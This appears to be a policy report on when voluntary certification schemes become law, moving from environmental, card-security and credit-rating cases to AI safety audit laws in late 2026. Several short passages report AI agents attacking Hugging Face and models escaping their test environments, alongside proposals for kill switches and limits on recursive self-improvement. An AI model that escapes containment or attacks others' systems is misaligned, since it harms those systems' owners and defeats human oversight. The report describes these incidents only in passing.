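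A voluntary scheme can also prevent a law. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) explains this by the cost of political campaigns to the public. In a simplified version of the argument, pollution does residents 100 units of harm, and a law would cut this to 40. Campaigning for the law would cost the residents 30 and gain them 60, so they would campaign. But if the polluters first cut the harm to 70 voluntarily, the law would gain the residents only another 30, which is no more than the campaign would cost. The residents would then have no reason to campaign, and the polluters would make only half the reduction that the law would have required.

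The residents are no worse off in this example, since the law and the campaign together would also have left them at 70. The polluters can do less when campaigning is harder. If a campaign cost 50, they would only have to cut the harm to 90, and if it cost 10, they would have to cut it to 50. Maxwell and colleagues found some evidence of this in data on toxic chemicals, using rising membership of conservation groups as a sign of a greater threat of regulation. Firms reduced their releases when membership rose, but that growth could also mean more pressure from customers and employees.

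To choose well, the residents need to know how much the polluters have really cut. Suppose the polluters announce a cut of 30 but make a cut of only 5. The residents suffer 95 of harm but think it is 70, so they don't campaign for a law, even though one would now gain them 55. A certifier that passes false claims therefore lets polluters forestall a law with a smaller real cut, which leaves the public worse off.

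Voluntary pollution cuts in one industry can have opposing motives. Innes and Sam (2008) list among the possible reasons a wish to deter tighter standards and a wish to bring them about to raise rivals' costs. *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Lyon 2000) adds that a government may offer companies a weak voluntary agreement because political opposition has already ruled out a tax, in which case the agreement isn't what prevented the tax. A scheme may also just postpone a law. In the model in *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but leads to delays.

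Experiments on public opinion give some support to each theory. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) told voters, activists and government officials about voluntary environmental programmes. Fairly modest programmes reduced support for strict regulation in all three groups, especially when every company in the industry had joined. But in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, Dana and Nadler (2019) found that when companies announce a change such as switching to cage-free eggs, public support for a law requiring it can rise, depending on people's politics.

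The two results are compatible. People may take an industry-wide programme as a sign that companies have dealt with a problem, and one company's announcement as a sign that the problem is real and the solution affordable. But both studies measured attitudes, which a legislature can ignore.

### Schemes that became binding

| Scheme | Voluntary start | An early binding rule | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|
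| Audits of company accounts | 19th century | US securities laws, 1933 and 1934 | The 1929 stock market crash |
| Green-building ratings (LEED) | 2000 | Boston's zoning code, 2007 | City climate policy |
| Payment-card security (PCI DSS) | 2004, through contracts | Minnesota, 2007 | A huge theft of card data |
| Climate disclosure (TCFD) | 2017 | Britain and New Zealand, 2021 | National climate targets and pressure from investors |
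| Offsets for airlines (CORSIA) | 2021 | International rules, from 2027 | A date fixed in the 2016 agreement |

Company audits fit the preparation theory best. By 1926, about four in five companies on the New York Stock Exchange hired outside auditors, so when Congress made audits compulsory after the 1929 crash, it could rely on an existing profession. Most listed companies had little to lose from the change.

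**Climate disclosure** became mandatory unusually fast. The Financial Stability Board, an international body of finance ministries, central banks and regulators, set up the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures (TCFD) in December 2015. In June 2017 the task force published 11 recommendations on what companies should tell investors about climate risk. Britain's financial regulator told the largest listed companies to follow them or explain why not, for financial years starting in 2021, and in April 2022 a law extended similar duties to more than 1,300 companies and partnerships. New Zealand passed a climate disclosure law in October 2021. Because regulators had sponsored the recommendations from the start, this is weaker evidence about schemes that companies design themselves.

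The European Union went further and then partly reversed course. Its Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive, in force since January 2023, was due to cover about 50,000 companies and required outside assurance of their reports. After complaints about cost and competitiveness, the European Commission proposed narrowing it in February 2025. The version the EU adopted a year later covers only companies with more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in turnover, which excludes well over 80% of the companies originally due to be covered.

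The EU also dropped a planned move from limited to reasonable assurance. In limited assurance, the auditor reports having found nothing wrong. Reasonable assurance takes more work, because the auditor has to conclude that the report is right. Verification is still compulsory in the EU, but for far fewer companies. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted a climate disclosure rule in March 2024, suspended it within weeks because of lawsuits, and stopped defending it a year later.

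**Green-building ratings** show that lawmakers can adopt a standard without requiring its certificate. The US Green Building Council, a nonprofit, launched LEED, which awards buildings points for features such as low energy use. Several cities first required it for their own buildings. Timothy Simcoe and Michael Toffel studied such policies in California and found that private developers in those cities then used LEED more and more local professionals trained in it. This is direct evidence that a government's own purchasing can increase voluntary private adoption and expertise.

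In 2007 Boston required large private projects to meet LEED's criteria, but developers only had to show that a building would qualify, not buy the certificate. California wrote its own green code, which was voluntary at first and became mandatory in 2011. The Council had helped create the demand for greener buildings, but neither rule guaranteed it customers. A government can also exclude a private standard. In 2011 Maine's governor ordered state building projects to use only green ratings that treated several timber-certification schemes equally, which at the time ruled out LEED.

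**Card security** was nearly compulsory before any state legislated. In December 2004 Visa, Mastercard and other card networks agreed on a common standard, PCI DSS, for protecting customers' card details. The networks impose the standard on banks by contract, and the banks require shops to follow it. A shop that ignores it can face penalties or lose the ability to take cards.

In January 2007 the retailer TJX disclosed that hackers had stolen tens of millions of card numbers. Minnesota responded that year by banning shops from keeping certain card data, which the card industry's security standard, PCI DSS, already prohibited. Nevada passed a broader law in 2009 requiring businesses that accept cards to comply with PCI DSS itself. Washington State's 2010 law makes some businesses pay banks for replacing cards after a breach, but exempts a business that passed a PCI DSS assessment in the year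 before the breach.

Few other states have done anything similar, probably because the contracts already bind the shops. Certification has not prevented large thefts either. Target passed its assessment in September 2013, and within about three months thieves had stolen the details of 40 million customer cards.

**CORSIA**, a United Nations scheme, requires airlines to offset growth in their emissions from international flights. Governments could choose whether to join its phases from 2021 to 2026. From 2027 it applies to most countries with a significant share of international air traffic, with exemptions for the poorest countries, small islands and landlocked developing countries. Governments agreed on these dates in 2016, so the mandatory phase was planned from the start and is weak evidence that voluntary schemes tend to become mandatory.

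CORSIA also fits the forestalling theory, because airlines were holding off a stricter duty while they prepared for a mild one. In 2012 the EU began charging airlines for carbon emissions on flights into and out of Europe. Other governments and many airlines objected, and the EU suspended the charge on long-haul flights while countries negotiated a global scheme, which became CORSIA. It required no offsetting from 2021 to 2023, because the pandemic had kept emissions below the baseline.

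### A scheme that didn't work

Responsible Care, the American chemical industry's code of conduct, is the best-studied voluntary scheme that never became law. The Chemical Manufacturers Association created it in 1989, five years after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. By then few people distinguished between chemical companies. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14%.

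Every member of the association had to adopt the code, which contained more than 100 management practices. Companies had to keep reducing waste, for example, but could decide by how much. A board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Companies graded their own progress, no outsider had to check it, and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

A voluntary scheme tempts companies to do less than their share. Lenox (2004) explains in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* that the whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails, so a member that cheats saves money and bears only part of the damage to the industry's reputation.

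King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether this happened, using data from 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each plant's emissions by toxicity and compared them with the level expected for a plant of its size and type. Firms that were dirty for their sector were more likely to take part, much as untrustworthy websites were more likely to buy TRUSTe's privacy seal.

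Membership didn't seem to make firms cleaner. After 1990, members improved more slowly than non-members on this measure, by 0.045 a year on a scale where firms typically differed by about 0.8. When King and Lenox compared each firm only with itself over time, the gap was no longer statistically significant, partly because few firms joined or left in those years. They are therefore cautious about claiming that the scheme did harm, but more confident that it didn't help.

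Total emissions followed a similar pattern. The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period. After allowing for size and other differences, the yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members once the scheme began, but by only about 2 points among members. This may be because the scheme drew public attention to the companies outside it, or because members reported their emissions more carefully.

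A later study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), found worse results. It followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and tried to account for companies choosing whether to join. It estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the scheme. Pollution from all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase amounts to about four years of lost progress.

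The association later tried to fix the scheme by requiring members to obtain third-party certification from 2005. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no detectable effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities. Accidents are rare enough that a modest benefit could go undetected, but that explanation is less convincing for emissions, which plants report every year. Certifiers mainly checked companies' management systems rather than their results.

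It is hard to say whether Responsible Care prevented any laws. Congress still tightened the Clean Air Act in 1990, a year after the scheme began, to cover 189 toxic air pollutants. One part of the scheme even helped to prepare a law. In 2002, after the September 11 attacks, the association added a security code for chemical plants. Members that had paid for guards and fences then supported federal rules that would bind non-members too, and Congress authorised such rules in 2006. They lapsed in July 2023, when Congress failed to renew them.

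King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which American nuclear companies set up in 1979 after the accident at Three Mile Island. The institute's safety ratings are private, but it can call on a government regulator. It twice showed the regulator its assessment of a plant, and in one case the regulator inspected the plant and ordered it to shut down. A scheme can apparently stay private and still work if its members fear the consequences of failing.

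Other schemes were set up in expectation of a law that was never passed. Members of the Chicago Climate Exchange, which opened in 2003, chose to accept binding limits on their emissions and traded permits. Many expected Congress to create a national market. The price of a permit for one tonne of carbon dioxide passed $7 in 2008 but was below 10 cents by the time the Senate abandoned climate legislation in 2010. The exchange stopped trading permits at the end of that year. The price fell partly because there were too many permits, but also because few people wanted them without the prospect of a national market.

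### Why the cases give no base rate

Five of the schemes described here became binding at least in part, but this does not show that most voluntary schemes do. People remember schemes that became law because companies still have to obey them, and forget schemes that closed after three years. Suppose that 10 of every 100 schemes become law, and that people remember 8 of those 10 and 9 of the other 90. Almost half of the 17 schemes they remember would be laws, although the true rate is 10%.

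No published study appears to follow a complete set of voluntary schemes from launch and count how many became mandatory. The closest is a 2015 review of about 160 voluntary schemes by the RSPB, a British conservation charity that often campaigns for regulation. The charity judged that more than four in five performed poorly on at least one measure, but did not examine whether they became law.

A proper count of how many voluntary schemes become mandatory would start from a list that someone compiled without knowing which ones did. One possible starting point is Jennifer Nash's table of the environmental codes that American trade associations imposed on their members, which gives the year each began. Researchers could check what had happened to each code after 10 and 20 years. They would have to decide what counts as becoming law, since LEED, for example, is partly binding in Boston and optional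 in many other places.

Even a complete count wouldn't show whether voluntary schemes cause laws. Nash finds that trade associations adopt voluntary codes only in industries that the public and government already distrust or consider unsafe. Those industries are also the most likely to face new laws. Suppose 40% of industries with a code are later regulated, compared with 20% of those without. Distrust alone could explain the whole difference. The codes might even have prevented some regulation, if 50% of the industries that adopted them would otherwise have been regulated.

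The cases suggest that an existing scheme affects what a law contains. After the crash and the TJX theft, legislators used rules and professions that already existed. Without them, legislators might still have passed a law, but a different one. So the history is better evidence about the form regulation takes than about how likely it is.

### What happens to the price of a certificate

A voluntary certificate sells only if somebody trusts it, but once a law requires one, a company has to buy it whether or not anyone trusts it. The cautious buyer in the earlier example would pay nothing for a certificate with a false-pass rate above about 24%. But a company that earns $50 million from a product it can't legally sell without the certificate would pay up to $50 million for it at any false-pass rate.

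Competition between certifiers would normally push the price well below that, towards the cost of the check, but it could also lower quality. If a thorough check costs $1 million, a superficial one costs $300,000 and both give the same legal right to sell, a company that cares only about that right will choose the superficial one. A superficial certifier in a voluntary scheme would risk losing its customers' trust and business, whereas under a mandate its main risk is that the regulator will notice the poor checks.

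EU law required breast implants to carry the CE mark, and the French manufacturer Poly Implant Prothèse paid a German company, TÜV Rheinland, to certify its quality system. In 2010 French inspectors discovered that the manufacturer had been filling implants with cheap industrial silicone. About 300,000 women had received the company's implants. TÜV Rheinland had announced its visits in advance, so the manufacturer's staff could hide the evidence, and the rules did not require it to test the implants themselves. In 2013 the European Commission recommended that certifiers make unannounced visits.

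In a 1999 article on credit ratings, the law professor Frank Partnoy argued that rating agencies sell "regulatory licences", meaning the legal permissions that come with a good rating. Since 1936, American regulators had restricted banks' purchases of bonds that the rating manuals classed as speculative. In 1975 the SEC began using ratings from agencies it recognised to decide how much capital brokers must hold. A good rating therefore made a bond more attractive to regulated investors even if it added no information beyond what was already in the bond's price. Partnoy thought this explained how the agencies could prosper while their ratings were often late or wrong.

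In February 2003 the SEC provided an unplanned test of the argument when it recognised a fourth agency, Dominion Bond Rating Service, which was already publishing ratings of many companies. Recognition gave investors no new information about the bonds, but it let them use Dominion's ratings to satisfy the rules. Darren Kisgen and Philip Strahan found that afterwards a company's borrowing cost fell by about 0.39 percentage points for each notch by which Dominion rated it above the other agencies. On a $100 million bond, that saves $390,000 a year. The effect was larger near the line between investment-grade and speculative bonds, where the legal permission matters most, although recognition might also have made investors trust Dominion more.

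A mandate also has advantages over a voluntary market. Careless companies can no longer stay silent about their safety, and rivals can't take business from careful companies by skipping the check. Steady demand gives assessors a reason to hire and train more people. But when every seller has the same certificate, it doesn't help buyers choose between them unless it comes with grades.

Prices may rise sharply at first because there are too few assessors. In 2002, after the accounting scandal at Enron, Congress required American public companies to assess their controls over financial reporting, and auditors to check them. A survey of 217 companies by the trade group Financial Executives International found an average first-year cost of about $4.4 million. By 2007 the average in its surveys was about $1.7 million, though the mix of companies had changed. Part of the saving came from companies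 and auditors learning how to do the work, and part came from less checking, because regulators relaxed the auditing standard that year.

A legal privilege can be hard to take away. In 2010, after the 2008 financial crisis, Congress told federal regulators to remove credit ratings from their rules, but the big agencies stayed highly profitable. Partnoy has since argued that investors still rely too much on ratings, partly because private contracts and investment guidelines refer to them. The agencies' defenders can reply that investors would be unlikely to keep using ratings they learned nothing from.

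## Is AI safety verification becoming mandatory?

As of early December 2026, several laws require frontier developers to publish safety documents, but few require any outside verification. Illinois has gone furthest, requiring yearly audits from 2028. Much other verification is voluntary or required only of companies that have chosen to do something else, such as sign a code.

### From promises to published frameworks

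The first steps were voluntary. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, promised the White House that outsiders would help test their models before release. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks and to explain how, if at all, outsiders were involved in assessing those risks. Neither set of promises carried a penalty for breaking it.

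The EU's AI Act obliges developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks. Signing the code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, is one way to show that they do. Signatories must bring in independent evaluators for such a model unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe, or the developer has searched and can't find anyone qualified. The second exception could matter a lot while the whole specialist workforce is a few hundred people. Meta refused to sign, so it has to show compliance in some other way.

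California's SB 53, also from 2025, is binding but doesn't require an audit. Large frontier developers must publish and follow a safety framework, and disclose how far outside evaluators were involved in their assessments. A developer that used none can comply by saying so. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required developers to hire an independent auditor every year, according to *SB 813* (2026), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a July hearing. Audit requirements were also removed from bills on companion chatbots and on AI in healthcare.

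The committee found a possible explanation in a letter opposing another bill, in which technology trade groups called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent" and said it lacked standards for both audits and auditors. That argument is largely true, though it also suits companies that don't want to be audited. The committee concluded that California first needed rules on who may conduct an audit.

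### California regulates the auditors first

SB 813 began as a weaker form of Ball's bargain, in which certification protects a developer from lawsuits. In the original version, California's attorney general would have licensed private certifiers for three years at a time. If a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed that its developer took reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. According to the drafts summarised in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), legislators removed this presumption, gave the attorney general's role to a new commission, and finally moved it to an existing body, the Government Operations Agency.

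Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 9 September 2026. The agency will designate independent verification organizations (IVOs) that have shown expertise in assessing AI risks. Auditors don't have to apply for this status, and developers don't have to hire them.

The law kept a weaker form of the legal protection. If someone sues over harm caused by a model, an audit under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, a phrase Mondaq calls unclear. In the earlier example, a presumption of reasonable care was worth $12 million a year. If an audit that was only relevant evidence cut the chance of losing in court from 25% to 22%, it would be worth $2.4 million. Victims could presumably cite an unfavourable audit too, which would make some developers wary of commissioning one.

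Newsom signed AB 1405 at the same time. From January 2029, nobody in California may sell or conduct a covered AI audit without registering with the state. Auditors can't check their own earlier work or assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, was responsible at the audited company for the subject of the audit. They must also keep their records for ten years. These rules don't require any developer to buy an audit.

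AB 1405 has two other gaps. It covers only audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law, so an insurer's test of whether a model can plan a cyberattack might fall outside it. The law bars auditors from jobs where a financial interest would impair their objectivity, but because it regulates the sale of audits, it can't treat the fee as such an interest. Evidence from Gujarat and from bond ratings suggests that the fee is one.

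On 18 September Newsom issued an executive order that brought forward the deadline for the IVO criteria from January 2028 to May 2027. He also asked experts whether California should place IVOs inside frontier companies and require a government-verified "kill switch". Their recommendations, released on 18 November, go much further than the laws he had signed ten weeks earlier. According to Random Lengths News, a Californian newspaper, the state would set baseline standards and companies would have to undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment. Under the proposals, the state could also order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

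The expert group included Gillian Hadfield, co-author of the regulatory-markets proposal. The group's recommendations are not law. The legislature would have to pass them, and Newsom's successor would have to decide whether to sign, because Newsom's term ends in January 2027.

### Three other states

Illinois's SB 315 includes the audit requirement that California left out. Large-model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028. The auditor gets access to whatever it reasonably needs, and its report must describe its methods, its conflicts of interest and any material failure to comply. The attorney general can read the report, while the public gets a summary. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill.

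The audit mainly checks whether a developer has complied with the law, which includes following its own framework, so it won't show whether the framework is adequate. Auditors must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which hardly exist for frontier AI.

New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to register by 1 January 2027 and, from then on, to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. The state has also started its own testing programme at Binghamton University, with more than 80 scientists and a publicly supported computing centre. The researchers don't depend on fees from the companies whose models they test, but, as Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* points out, they can study only what companies disclose publicly. Embedded evaluators see much more, but they work on terms the company helped to write.

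Connecticut has chosen to pilot independent verification. Governor Ned Lamont signed SB 5, a broad AI law, after a technology trade group asked him to veto it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

### The bill in Congress

The main federal proposal started as a June 2026 discussion draft from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. The draft would have required twice-yearly audits by licensed IVOs and given those IVOs a liability shield, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. It would also have overridden state AI laws for three years, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported.

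The two introduced a revised version, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. Its requirements depend on a developer's size, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years, with revenues above $50 million, would need a yearly audit of whether they comply with the Act. Those that have spent at least $10 billion, with revenues above $5 billion, would also need a licensed IVO to continuously assess whether their safeguards are good enough. Breaking either requirement could cost a developer up to $1 million per violation per day.

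The second duty is unusual because the IVO must judge results as well as paperwork. Safeguards are good enough if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model is worth $20 billion a year to society and might cause a $1 trillion disaster. Its safeguards pass if the yearly chance of disaster is 1%, because the expected harm is $10 billion, but fail if the chance is 3%, because the expected harm rises to $30 billion. No current test can reliably distinguish a 1% chance from a 3% chance, so IVOs would have to rely heavily on judgement, and a developer could look for an IVO likely to judge its model favourably.

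An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model, including its use inside the company, for 45 days on a preliminary finding or 90 days on a final one.

The bill is still in committee. By mid-November it had 11 co-sponsors from both parties, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Trahan is already rewriting it and may go ahead without Obernolte, who hasn't agreed to the changes, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Her new version adds audits of recursive self-improvement and would leave stricter state laws in place.

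Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but a Republican president can still veto their bills. At a panel on 1 December, neither a Utah legislator who supports AI regulation nor the head of a privacy group expected a comprehensive federal law within a year (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

Meanwhile, the White House has preferred voluntary arrangements. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. The accord has no legal force, so a company could dismiss its auditor without breaking the law.

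### Who has to do what

| Measure | Who it affects | What they have to do | From when | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promises of 2023 and 2024 | Companies that made them | Involve outside testers, or explain their role | 2023 and 2024 | Voluntary |
| EU code of practice | Signatories | Bring in outside evaluators, with exceptions | 2025 | Conditional |
| California SB 53 | Large frontier developers | Publish and follow a safety framework | January 2026 | Binding, no audit |
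| White House Accord | Six companies | Have internal controls and an external auditor | Signed September 2026 | Voluntary |
| New York RAISE Act | Large developers | Register, publish frameworks, report incidents | January 2027 | Binding, no audit |
| California SB 813 | Auditors that want IVO status | Meet the state's criteria, due by May 2027 | Law in force January 2027 | Voluntary |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developers with revenue above $500 million | Hire an outside auditor every year | 2028 | Binding |
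| California AB 1405 | AI auditors | Register and meet independence rules | January 2029 | Binding on auditors only |
| Connecticut pilot | Participants | Try out independent verification | Law signed in 2026 | Pilot |
| California's November recommendations | AI companies | Undergo independent testing at every stage | No date | Proposal |
| FRONTIER Act | Developers that have spent $1 billion or more on AI | Yearly audit, plus an IVO for the largest | No date | Bill in committee |

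If no other laws pass, a large developer could get through 2027 without any American state requiring it to hire an auditor. Illinois will then require audits, a year before California requires auditors to register.

### OpenAI's plan for a federal law

In June OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law. Under it, the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would have to evaluate the most capable models before release, and developers would hire an auditor every year. Congress would also override state laws on the same risks. Khan (2026) reviewed the plan line by line in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology.

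Khan's most serious criticism is that CAISI could not stop a release. A developer that disagreed with a finding would only have to publish the finding and explain its response. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. For example, if CAISI could evaluate 10 models a year and developers submitted 15, five could be released without a finished evaluation. Khan suggests a limited extension of the deadline instead, or funding that grows with the number of models.

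She also worries that Congress could abolish the state laws in a day, while the tests and auditors meant to replace them would take years to build, and that there might be no working rules in between. Some of the tests don't exist, since there is no agreed way to measure recursive self-improvement or loss of control. CAISI would develop them together with the companies it measures, so a neutral law could depend on benchmarks that the industry had shaped.

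Khan questions whether private auditors are needed. The federal government uses them to check the security of cloud services because there are too many services for officials to assess. There are about five frontier developers, so government staff could audit them directly, perhaps sooner and with less conflict of interest. The government would still need access to the models, and it would need to hire people with experience at frontier companies, who are expensive. The draft House bill implied funding of about $100 million a year.

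Anthropic's proposal, published eight days after OpenAI's, would let the government block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests. Independent evaluators would publish their own review of a developer's risk report and say whether the redactions were reasonable. Anthropic also suggested government or pooled funding for evaluators, which would deal with the fee problem that the Illinois law and the FRONTIER Act leave unresolved.

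### Moves in the other direction

Some commitments have weakened. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its safety policy and dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. An auditor can check a company only against promises the company still makes, so under a law like Illinois's, dropping a difficult promise makes the audit easier to pass.

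A law in force since July delayed part of the EU's AI Act. It postponed the duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027, and the duties for AI built into regulated products until August 2028. The duties include checks that a system meets the Act's requirements, although suppliers would do many of these themselves. The delay doesn't cover the separate rules for general-purpose models.

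The US federal government has tried to limit state AI laws. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them and withheld some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy under which federal rules would override parts of laws like Colorado's AI Act. By then Colorado, which was facing lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department, had replaced the Act with a weaker law based on giving people notice. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes EPIC's view that only Congress can override state law.

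Political pressure may have done more than legal action so far to hold back state AI rules. In February the White House told Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill requiring large developers to publish safety plans. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Its Republican sponsor, Doug Fiefia, then beat a sitting state senator in a primary and plans to bring the bill back. Utah is now considering compulsory audits as well.

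Congress has been less willing to stop states from regulating AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Federal proposals have changed since then. The June proposal would override state laws for three years, the July proposal would override them only on transparency, audits and incident reports, and the November proposal would set a minimum standard that states could exceed.

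### Preparing for a law or holding one off?

Much of this fits the theory that voluntary schemes prepare the way for laws. The idea of an IVO passed from Fathom, which sponsored SB 813, into California law and the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic argued in 2024 that third-party testing would probably become a legal requirement, but that governments and companies should try prototypes first. By June 2026 its chief executive wanted binding rules.

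Anthropic's two changes of position that year are also consistent with each other, because a law that stops every developer would hurt Anthropic less than pausing alone. Amodei's own explanation is that the risks have become clearer, and both explanations could be true.

Some evidence also supports the forestalling theory, in which companies offer a milder scheme to avoid a stricter law. OpenAI's blueprint would replace state laws with a federal evaluation that can't block a release. The White House Accord gave opponents of regulation an alternative to point to. But California's experts still recommended compulsory tests seven weeks later, and Trahan still strengthened her bill. Two months is too short to tell whether the accord has prevented a stricter law or the law is just slow to pass.

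The move towards compulsory checks was under way before the incidents of summer 2026. The Illinois legislature passed SB 315 in May, and the federal draft and both companies' proposals appeared in June, before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July.

The incidents probably sped up the move toward mandatory verification. When Newsom signed SB 813, Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, cited that week's news about the dangers of AI agents in his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. Nine days later, the governor's order made the IVO deadline eight months earlier. The November recommendations, which include the power to shut models down, followed dozens of incidents in which models escaped their test environments.

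Even so, the two California laws signed eight weeks after the attack don't require any developer to undergo an audit. By November the election was also an influence, and nobody can separate its effect from that of the incidents. In one exit poll, 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, though some of them may have been thinking mainly about electricity bills.

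### Would compulsory checks work?

A law can require an audit without changing much. In 2021 New York City required yearly bias audits of AI hiring tools. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) says the law's scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour. The law applies only if a tool largely replaces human judgement, and employers decide whether theirs does. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18.

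The Center, a civil liberties group, supports outside assessment but warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than people. Its arguments imply that a good system needs assessors who are independent of the companies they assess and who examine the ways AI is most likely to hurt people. Their tests have to measure what they are supposed to measure, which the Center's companion explainer, *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), calls notoriously difficult. The problems they find also have to lead to action.

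On the last condition, Miranda Bogen, who co-wrote the Center's paper, said that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). The FRONTIER Act provides some of these tools through emergency suspensions and daily fines. But a suspension requires an imminent catastrophe, so an assessor who found a serious but less urgent weakness would have to rely on weaker pressure.

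The Center fears that the industry will come to control its assessors. Supporters of the FRONTIER Act reply that IVOs would compete and that the government could revoke their licences, which Fathom says could happen when a verifier's work "does not hold up in the field". But revocation works only for failures common enough to be counted, as with Hadfield and Clark's private regulators, and developers could still choose a lenient verifier. A better safeguard in the bill is a yearly report to Congress by government auditors on whether IVOs are still independent of the industry.

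**Barriers to entry.** The Center also warns of "regulatory moats", rules that large companies can afford to follow and newcomers can't. Khan makes a similar point about OpenAI's plan, which doesn't say where the threshold would be or who would pay. The FRONTIER Act's thresholds make audit fees a minor problem. A company that has just reached the lowest threshold has spent $1 billion on AI in three years, and a $1 million audit in each of those years would have added 0.3%. Newcomers might be hurt more by a long wait for one of the few qualified auditors, or by standards written around OpenAI's and Anthropic's methods.

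If Congress wrote today's tests into law, they would soon be out of date. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, likes the FRONTIER Act because it licenses organisations to judge whether a developer's framework is adequate and leaves the technical standards out of the statute. But this flexibility means a developer can't be sure in advance what will pass. Matt Schruers, who heads the trade group that opposed Connecticut's law, argues that legislators should first define what an audit measures and draw on established standards bodies.

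**Everyday harms.** The Center says industry proposals concentrate on catastrophes and may miss damage to civil rights. A model could pass every test for biological weapons and still help an employer discriminate. Khan thinks the narrow focus is defensible because catastrophes are the worst outcomes and fewer risks are easier to regulate, but she adds that it also suits the companies. The FRONTIER Act would leave states free to regulate how businesses use AI, so other laws could address discrimination, but an audit under the Act would reveal little about it.
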